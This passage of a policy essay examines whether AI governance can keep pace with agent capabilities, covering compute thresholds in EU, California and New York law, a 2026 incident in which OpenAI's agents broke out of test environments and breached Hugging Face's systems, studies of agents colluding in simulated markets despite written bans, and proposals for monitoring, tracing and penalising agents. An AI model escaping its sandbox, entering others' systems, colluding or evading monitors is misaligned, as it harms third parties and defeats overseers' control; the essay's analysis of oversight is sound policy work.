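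Two newer sources bring the measurements closer to real work. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

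The other source is the companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. They succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for running models (25%). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from OpenAI's data that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes, a thirty-third of the length that benchmark trends imply. Google's data gives about 9 minutes.

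The figures are low partly because they require 80% reliability. On OpenAI's numbers, the horizon at 50% reliability would be very roughly two to three hours. If horizons kept doubling every four months, agents would close a 33-fold gap in about 20 months. Naam's stronger objection is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, benchmarks are a poor guide to how fast agents are improving as well as to how capable they are now.

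Base models may be improving faster than they used to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caveats that the true overall figure could be from 1.3 to 3 and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement.

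There is therefore good evidence that the capabilities of base models grow within months, at least on work that software can check. For combinations that outsiders assemble, the evidence consists of individual gains, such as the improvement from good skills, and doesn't include a measured rate of growth.

### Would a new combination trigger any duty?

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual computer calculations) to train it. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A bank that connected four existing agents would use no training compute, so these rules would not apply to it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and its criteria include the tools the model can access. The Act therefore partly accounts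 for capability that doesn't come from training, but the designation still applies to a model and its provider.

Other parts of the Act depend on how a system is used. If the bank extended its system to decide who gets a loan, the system would count as high-risk however little compute went into it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

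California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has similar thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Another California law, AB 316, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

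| Law, as of December 2026 | What brings someone under it | Would a new combination of existing agents trigger a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providing a model above 10^25 FLOP, or one the Commission designates | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providing or using AI for a listed purpose, such as credit scoring | Yes, if the purpose is listed, but not before December 2027 |
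| California SB 53 | Having trained a model above 10^26 FLOP | No, for anyone who has not trained such a model |
| California AB 316 | A lawsuit over harm involving AI | No duty in advance, but it removes one possible defence |
| New York RAISE Act | Being a large developer of models above a similar threshold | No, and none of its duties apply until January 2027 |

Unlike the bank, large developers are subject to SB 53, which requires their frameworks to cover catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. That requirement could cover a swarm inside OpenAI, though starting the swarm would not create a new duty.

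AI rules can take years to apply, but legislators can move quickly when they ask for less. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main high-risk duties will not apply until more than six and a half years later. If time horizons doubled every seven months throughout that period, they would grow about 2,800-fold. In California, a state senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it was in force a year later. It was less demanding than a bill the governor had vetoed in 2024.

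### Why training compute is a weaker signal than it was

Compute thresholds were meant to single out the few models that might be dangerous without burdening everyone else. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that they work less well when people can raise a model's performance by spending more compute each time they use it. This is inference compute, which pays for longer reasoning, repeated attempts or more agents. He offers a rule of thumb:

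effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP has used a tenth of the training compute needed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. By the rule, giving it 10,000 times as much inference adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. About 27 times the usual inference would lift it to the level of a 10^25 model, and about 720 times would lift it to 10^26. In each case, the law would still treat it as a 10^24 model.

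An orchestrator with many workers is one way to use that inference, but the rule probably overstates the benefit. Ord points out that many methods plateau, after which more compute adds nothing, and that the gains are largest where software can verify the answer. The tests of large teams described earlier show both limits.

Counting inference in the threshold would not solve the problem. As Ord explains, the current rules are meant to identify dangerous objects, while a rule about inference would have to identify dangerous uses. The same downloaded model might be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and its developer might not know about either customer.

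Outsiders can also add capability with a little training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs) can produce comparable capability with far less compute.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that the thresholds still work as a first screen but cannot be a complete system of regulation. When a combination of models depends on a leading one, that model's developer is already subject to the rules and can investigate misuse or close an account. The thresholds miss much more when all the models are small, or when the developer no longer controls them.

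### Would anyone notice?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a test of how quickly people notice what a large group of agents is doing. Conditions were close to the best case for noticing, because a single company ran all the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | An agent gains access to private files at Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the last agents | 2 |
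| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 10 |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it is slowing development | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 46 |

When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack and went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still couldn't tell which model was behind them. According to a Reuters account in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat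 was over.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

A gain in capability may have no visible effect for months, so it can be harder to notice than an attack, whose victim may raise the alarm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It published this view on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. If specialists with access to internal data can disagree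 about one company's models, a regulator would have little chance of spotting a similar change across a network of agents.

Outsiders can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, partly on the grounds that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

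When outsiders assemble agents into larger systems, their work is easier to observe because much of it happens in public. But nobody is responsible for testing what the best combinations can do.

### How costly was a late correction?

In July, late correction was disruptive but possible, because OpenAI could change its own systems and didn't have to find thousands of separate operators. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It resumed its largest planned training run on 28 August, having investigated and strengthened its controls within six weeks of announcing that its models were responsible.

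The damage outside OpenAI was harder to determine. On 29 July, the company was still working with outside security advisers to confirm what its models had done to Hugging Face and other third parties (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models had also entered other third-party systems. Although a developer can stop an agent immediately, it can't retrieve information the agent has already passed on.

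Official inquiries took longer to begin. A coalition of US states wrote to OpenAI in August to demand transparency, and by 26 August Alabama's attorney general had opened an investigation, according to Insurance Journal. These authorities used existing powers, so they did not have to wait for a new AI law. But they acted only after the attack was over, and it is unclear whether the attack would have counted as a reportable incident under California's SB 53, whose definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk.

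The incident supports the view that how difficult late correction is depends on how many parties have to act and whether the harm can be undone, but it gives little support to the broader claim that late correction is always prohibitively difficult. If the same agents had run on downloaded models under hundreds of operators, OpenAI's pause would have stopped none of them.

### Why governance might keep up

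The capabilities that agents show in tests don't affect most of the economy until organisations use them, and in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately coordinating agents outside programming. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) gives a reason to expect such delays. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology first have to invest in new processes, training and data, which official statistics mostly don't count as output. Measured productivity may therefore fall before it rises, forming a J on a graph. A bank that wants agents to prepare its reports, for example, has to reorganise its records and decide who signs off the results. During these delays, regulators can learn from early adopters.

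But adoption can be slow on average and still very fast in a few places. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day, more than double the month before. A criminal group could also adopt agents quickly, because it wouldn't have to reorganise departments such as accounts. Slow average adoption gives regulators time to deal with effects on jobs and markets, but much less time to deal with misuse or risks inside the laboratories.

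Cost may also slow the spread of assembled capability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord explains that if capability comes from inference, users pay for it each time they use it. Work that would cost a dollar an hour with a better-trained model might cost $10,000 an hour with a weaker model that needs 10,000 times the compute. People could then study a new capability before it became cheap enough to spread. Ord expects prices to fall eventually, but regulators would have some warning if someone showed them the expensive version.

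General law also covers new combinations from the first day. A company can breach a contract through an agent, and competition authorities can investigate sellers whose agents fix prices. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, so people injured by a defective product can claim without proving that the maker was at fault. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the whole product.

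These laws are weaker where responsibility is unclear. Someone has to trace the harm to a defendant, which is difficult if the records belong to ten companies. Offences such as computer hacking usually require intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no such intent. General law is better at compensating people for ordinary harms than at preventing rare and very large ones.

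Developers can act faster than any of these laws, as OpenAI did when it paused. But each company decides for itself when to pause and resume, and competition discourages long pauses. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all the leading laboratories to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR's November report on Anthropic found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

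### Is AI progress feeding on itself?

Governance would have the least time if AI kept speeding up its own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would accelerate even with no additional researchers or chips. In simplified form, the strength of the loop is

strength = return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

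Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If the strength is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is below 1, progress slows unless companies keep adding people and computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, or about 0.6 of the threshold. The estimate is rough, and they find evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

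Even a loop that passed 1 might stall. Suppose two steps of training use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, total compute would fall only by half, and the other step would limit further progress. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that matter for most of the economy. The narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones.

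Their result is good evidence that a capability explosion is not already under way. It is much weaker evidence that rules can keep up, because laws that take several years to make can fall behind even steady growth. The result also concerns the development of better models, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for decentralised tool assembly, where an explosion would require each new skill or harness to make the next one easier to build.

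### Where the argument holds

The speed premise is sound for better base models from the leading laboratories. The claim that rules miss this growth is mostly wrong, since the thresholds in the EU, California and New York apply to these developers. The weakness is that regulators learn about new capabilities late and largely from the companies themselves, as with the models that may have crossed Anthropic's threshold in July. Problems can still be corrected while the models remain on the developer's own computers.

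AI-specific rules mostly don't cover agent systems that third parties build on commercial models, unless the systems serve a listed high-risk purpose. Nobody has to test these systems as a whole, so gains in their capabilities could also go unnoticed. The provider of the base model can still cut off access. The law is behind here, but the known gains from skills and harnesses don't yet add up to a sustained trend, so there is little evidence that capabilities are advancing rapidly.

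The argument is most worrying for combinations that run on open-weight models. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so it may be impossible to correct problems late. But the evidence of rapid growth is also weakest for these combinations. Open-weight models still lag behind the leading ones, and anyone who uses thousands of agents to make up the difference has to pay for the computing. If open-weight models keep pace and inference becomes much cheaper, those limits will weaken, and regulators would have little warning under the laws in force in December 2026.

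## What could govern systems that no single party runs?

When agents from several companies hire each other, nobody runs the whole system. Researchers have proposed identifiers, penalties, insurance and supervised markets to govern such systems. They have tested a few of these measures, mostly in simulations.

Suppose company A organises conferences, and its orchestrator needs 40 hotel rooms. Through a marketplace, it hires company C's agent to book the rooms and company B's agent to check that the booking went through. The hotel takes hours to confirm group bookings, so B's agent finds no confirmation and reports that the booking has failed. A's orchestrator orders the rooms again, and C's agent books another 40. After five orders, A has 200 rooms. When the confirmations arrive, the orchestrator cancels the extra 160, which the hotel's terms allow for free. By then the hotel has turned other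 guests away, so the rooms stay empty and, at $150 each, the hotel loses $24,000.

None of the three companies intended this, and each agent roughly followed its brief. Several parties could have prevented the loss, but each had only part of the information.

| Party | What it could see | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Its own five orders and B's reports | Checked with the hotel before reordering |
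| Company B | No confirmation on the hotel's website | Reported "not confirmed yet" instead of "failed" |
| Company C | Five identical orders from one customer | Asked A whether it wanted 200 rooms |
| The marketplace | A hiring C five times in one afternoon | Paused the hiring |
| The companies' model providers | The text their own customers' agents sent to the model | Suspended an account |
| The hotel | Five group bookings from C, which books for many customers | Limited C's bookings or charged a deposit |

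By default the hotel pays, because it offered free cancellation. A deposit might have prevented the loss without any new AI rule, since A would have had to pay it five times. But the hotel would have needed to foresee the problem, and agents will make mistakes that nobody has foreseen.

### DeepMind's four layers

In their paper on patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with each other in controlled markets with four layers of safeguards:

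- *Market design* sets the terms of trade. Every agent has an identifier that leads to a legal owner, even if another agent created it. Agents pay for costs they impose on others, and before taking on high-stakes tasks they deposit a bond, which they lose if they cause harm through malice or negligence. Circuit breakers slow or pause trading when activity suddenly rises.
- *Baseline agent safety* is the minimum standard for entering the market. An agent has to resist malicious instructions, leave a record that people can audit, and stop on command along with any work it has delegated.
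- *Monitoring and oversight* is for problems that the rules did not anticipate. Software tracks dealings in real time, testers attack the market to find weaknesses, and independent overseers can investigate and intervene.
- *Regulation* adds outside authority through liability law, safety standards, insurance, international agreements and limits on how much power one group of agents can build up.

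In the hotel case, the marketplace had the best chance to step in. A circuit breaker for repeated hiring could have stopped the second or third order, if someone had set it to respond to such a small pattern. All three agents would probably have passed safety tests. Overseers might have learned of the problem only when the hotel complained, and liability law would have determined who paid.

The argument for several layers is that one can catch what another misses. If each layer independently missed 30% of harmful events, fewer than 1% would get past all four. Tomašev and colleagues note that this depends on the layers failing for different reasons. The hotel bookings could get past all four because each booking looked legitimate. If a tenth of harmful events looked this ordinary to every layer, about 11% of all harmful events would get through.

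### The cost of insulating a market

The most demanding part of Tomašev and colleagues' market design is its insulation from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information through approved gateways, and people would check the agents' outputs before they affected the real world.

Complete insulation would have protected the hotel, because C's agent could not have booked a room, but A would then have had no reason to hire that agent. An agent market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, and any channel that lets it do so can also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem, and therefore prefer a partly open market in which every channel is defined and monitored.

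Checking outputs by hand is expensive. If a marketplace handled 100,000 jobs a day and a person spent one minute on each, it would need about 210 full-time reviewers, which at $30 an hour would cost 50 cents a job. If one job in 5,000 caused a $24,000 loss, the average loss would be $4.80 a job, so the reviewers would have to prevent just over a tenth of the losses to cover their cost. They might not manage that, because a reviewer who saw a single order for 40 rooms would have no reason to refuse it. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its human checkers. Human review makes more sense for a few large decisions, such as payments above a certain amount.

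### Making compliance the best choice

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build on DeepMind's proposal but focus on incentives. They doubt that training or written instructions will reliably restrain capable agents, so they want to make breaking the rules unprofitable, whatever an agent's goals.

Pierucci and colleagues' central device is a governance graph, which publicly lists the standings an agent can have (such as active, warned, fined and suspended) and the rules for moving between them. One program, the Oracle, checks agents' visible actions against the rules. Another, the Controller, applies the penalties and records them in a log. An agent that behaves well for long enough returns to good standing. They compare this with telling agents what not to do without setting any penalty.

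For an agent that only wants profit, a penalty is large enough if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule

Suppose A could gain $2,000 by deliberately holding spare rooms, and the marketplace detected one case in five. The penalty would have to be at least $10,000 to deter A. Even then, it would work only if A couldn't abandon its account and return under another name, so the marketplace would need reliable identifiers and, preferably, a bond that A had already paid.

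Pierucci and colleagues argue that this approach also suits large groups, because designers need to verify the set of rules only once, whereas a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, any of which might behave badly together. This is too optimistic, because a verified set of rules could become inadequate if more capable agents can gain more from a violation than the penalty takes away, or can hide the violation from the Oracle.

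A companion paper with the same main title, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), tests the idea in a simulated market. Two agents act as competing firms and repeatedly decide how much of each of two products to make. The price of each product falls as total output rises. The firms can collude without exchanging messages if each concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival.

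The researchers compared a market without rules, one where the agents' instructions banned collusion, and one with a governance graph, where fines ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profit. They ran each version 90 times, spread over six pairings of base models.

| Version | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 5.6% |

The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect, and two agents running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it.

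The graph's advantage is large, but the test has an important weakness. The Oracle penalised the same signs of a divided market that the researchers used to score collusion, and the agents received notices about what it monitored, so they may have learned to avoid those signs more than to compete. Total profits fell by 16%, as they would under competition, though fines may explain part of the fall. The threat of a fine was often not enough by itself, since the Controller stepped in during 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

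In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) adapted the governance graph to a market of 18 agents that needed each other's goods, and gradually added 16 agents that always cheated. Over the whole run, honest agents averaged 1,288 points with the graph, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk to each other. They did best, averaging 1,556 points, when they could hand a trade to a neutral mediator. If both sides did so, neither could take the other's goods without paying.

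Ng and Shen ran each version only once. In a later test of mediation, they replaced the simple cheats with agents instructed to sabotage the market, and honest agents' earnings rose by 14%. They suggest that the saboteurs added useful trade. The increase could also be due to chance, in which case the graph's 7% gain could be too.

Penalties are less suited to accidents like the hotel bookings, because A's orchestrator wasn't trying to gain anything. A fine for unused rooms would give A a reason to instruct its orchestrator more carefully, but only once someone had made that rule. Mediation might have helped more, because if the marketplace had placed the bookings itself, it would have had all five orders in one place and could have flagged the second.

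### Identifying agents and recording delegation

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that agents need shared external systems, much as drivers need traffic lights as well as lessons. One such system would connect an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Another would certify claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID would carry this information and could link the agent to any subagents it created.

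If the marketplace had given A's request for 40 rooms a job number, and every agent had passed it on when delegating or acting, C's agent would have shown it to the hotel with each booking. The hotel could then have refused the second booking for the same job. The hotel would have to pay for a check in its booking software, and the marketplace would have to run the numbering. This would help only if A's orchestrator kept the same number when it reordered. If it opened a new job each time, the hotel could still tell from the agent ID that all five bookings came from one customer, but not whether that customer had made a mistake or was planning five conferences.

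The systems websites use now do less than this. Chan and colleagues explain that a login token, which lets software act on a user's account, works for one service and can't link an agent's activity across several. Several users may share one internet address, so an address doesn't always identify a single user.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose recording agents' decisions in a log that nobody can alter undetected. Each entry would contain a code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changed an old entry, the codes would no longer match. The log would still preserve errors, such as the incorrect report from B's agent that the booking had failed.

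Another proposal identifies agents without giving them IDs. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that a victim can see the harm but not the account behind it, while the model provider can see the account but not the harm. Their method connects the two in three steps:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it.
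2. The agent passes the phrase to its base model.
3. The provider searches its logs for that phrase within a short period and finds the account.

The researchers report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to hide. But an operator could try to evade detection by having software reword everything before the model receives it. To counter this, the researchers use clues that the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so removing them also makes the agent worse at its job.

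The hotel's booking references might work as phrases of this kind, because each is unique and C's agent has to read it. But the search would lead only to C, which the hotel already knew about, and finding A would still require C's records or a job number. Tracing would also come too late to fill the rooms, though it could help the hotel recover its money.

### Who should pay?

Tomašev and colleagues see a precedent in company law, which can hold a firm liable as a whole without working out which employee was at fault. The comparison only partly helps, because a firm has assets and usually still exists when the claim arrives, whereas the team that booked the hotel rooms had no assets and broke up after one job. The law would have to specify which of the companies behind the team are liable.

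One option is to make A liable for whatever its orchestrator sets in motion. The hotel would have one party to claim from, and A would have a strong reason to supervise the orchestrator. But A might be unable to pay, and B and C would have less reason to be careful. Alternatively, each company could pay according to its share of the fault. That seems fairer, but the hotel would need all three companies' records to prove what happened. A third option would let the hotel claim the full amount from any of the three. The hotel would probably get its money, but B might have to pay $24,000 over a job that earned it $5, and then try to recover A's and C's shares from them.

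Insurance would make losses under any of these rules easier to bear. If a loss of $24,000 occurred once in 5,000 jobs, a premium of $4.80 a job would cover it, excluding the insurer's own costs. Customers would pay for this through higher prices. Tomašev and colleagues add that insurers could charge more for risky agents and refuse those without adequate safeguards, so insurance could work partly as a licence to trade.

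But insurers need a record of past losses to set a fair premium, and new kinds of agents don't have one. Many agents also run on the same base model, so a single flaw could produce thousands of claims in a week. Insurers handle similar problems with floods and earthquakes by charging more or limiting what they cover.

Common standards would help insurers compare agents. Tomašev and colleagues want standards for safety, disclosure and incident reporting, with lighter requirements for small companies. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues listed agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still had to fill.

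### What marketplaces and model providers could do

A marketplace is well placed to enforce rules under federated governance because companies need its permission to trade there. The law could require it to verify owners, assign each job a number, hold bonds and keep records, and it would probably pass the cost on in its fees. But once A and C have met through the marketplace, they can avoid both the fees and the checks by doing business directly.

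Researchers also disagree about how much a marketplace should reveal. Pierucci and colleagues want the rules to be public so that agents can work out that breaking them would leave them worse off. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the exact triggers for intervention secret, because agents could otherwise stay just below the limit. A marketplace could do some of both by publishing what it forbids and the penalties, but not how it detects violations, much as tax authorities do. Outsiders would then find it harder to check whether the marketplace treated everyone equally.

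Model providers are in a weaker position. If A, B and C use three different providers, each provider sees only one company's part of the job. Even a provider that served all three would have to connect its customers' accounts and interpret their business dealings before it could recognise the duplicate bookings. A more realistic rule would require providers to keep logs for a limited time, answer authorised requests to trace an agent, and warn or suspend the customer responsible, though none of this would have prevented the hotel's loss.

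Providers could more easily monitor how much inference each customer uses. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run generated roughly 1.5 billion tokens an hour, and a provider would notice a customer using that much. If the customer split the work evenly among ten providers, each would see about 150 million tokens an hour, and the providers would have to share information to discover the whole swarm.

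Using a lot of computing isn't harmful in itself, and the three agents that emptied the hotel used very little. Monitoring inference is therefore more useful for deciding which large swarms to examine than for catching ordinary losses. Tomašev and colleagues would also treat it as a warning sign if an agent in a market created new agents unusually fast.

### Open-weight models run privately

If C runs an open-weight model on its own servers, no model provider can monitor or suspend it. Chocron and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their method, which does work for open-weight models that a hosting company runs for customers.

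Marketplace rules, bonds and penalties can still affect C wherever its model runs, as long as it seeks to do business. Chan and colleagues argue that restricting whom an agent can deal with restricts the harm it can do. The hotel could refuse bookings from agents without an ID, and a bank could refuse their payments. The more an agent needs such organisations to cooperate, the more control they have over it.

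This control doesn't work when an agent needs nobody's cooperation, for instance when it breaks into a computer or sends scam messages from stolen accounts. The operator would still be breaking the law, but investigators would have to find that person by ordinary methods. Chocron and colleagues consider those methods adequate for individual cases but too slow for large numbers.

The measures differ both in how far they have got and in which governance tiers they reach.

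| Measure | Status | Tiers it can reach | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms, such as deposits | In use | All, if the parties have a contract | Problems nobody foresaw |
| Logins and identity checks by separate services | In use | All, at services that require them | Jobs spread over several services |
| Account suspension by model providers | In use | All, for hosted models | Privately run models |
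| Tracing through provider logs | Tested | All, for hosted models | Privately run models |
| Governance graph | Tested in simulated markets | Singular and federated | Open environments, where nobody can impose the penalties |
| Mediated trades | Tested in one simulated market | Singular and federated | Deals made elsewhere |
| Agent IDs and job numbers for delegated work | Proposed | All, if enough services demand them | Agents that need no service's cooperation |
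| Insulated markets with bonds | Proposed | Singular and federated | Agents outside the market |
| Insurance as a condition of entry | Proposed | Federated | Flaws that affect many agents at once |
| Inference monitoring as a warning of large swarms | Proposed | All, for hosted models | Privately run models and work split among providers |

### Cost, privacy and concentration of power

Safeguards can do more harm than they prevent. In one version of Ng and Shen's market, agents could sign binding contracts with penalties for breaking them. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk, and honest agents earned less. Contracts took several steps, and agents often refused to sign. Mediation may be a better safeguard, since it added just one simple action and honest agents earned more, although this was a single run. Safer agents may also lose customers to cheaper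 ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful companies charge more, but this works only if customers can trust the certificates.

Privacy is a harder problem. A job number could reveal A's plans to its competitors, and provider logs contain whatever customers typed. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and release it only to someone with a legitimate claim. In the hotel case, the job number would not need to name A. Chocron and colleagues would limit each search to a short period and record who asked for it. These limits reduce the risk of misuse, but providers would still have to keep the logs, and someone could steal them.

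The objection about power applies most to the strongest measures. Whoever runs the directory of agents, the log and the penalties can shut a company out of the market. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their plan needs some central enforcement. They also accept that a powerful group of people, or the agents themselves, could capture it and use the safeguards against others.

One option is to divide power among several parties. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent overseers and mention a proposal for licensed private auditors to compete for the work. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a separation of powers for economies of agents. But competition among auditors can reward leniency. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Research from 2009 found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy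 than those it didn't certify.

Public rules and a complete log offer some protection. If the marketplace suspended C unfairly, C could point to the rule and use the log to show that it had not broken the rule. C would still need a court or regulator with authority over the marketplace to hear the complaint.
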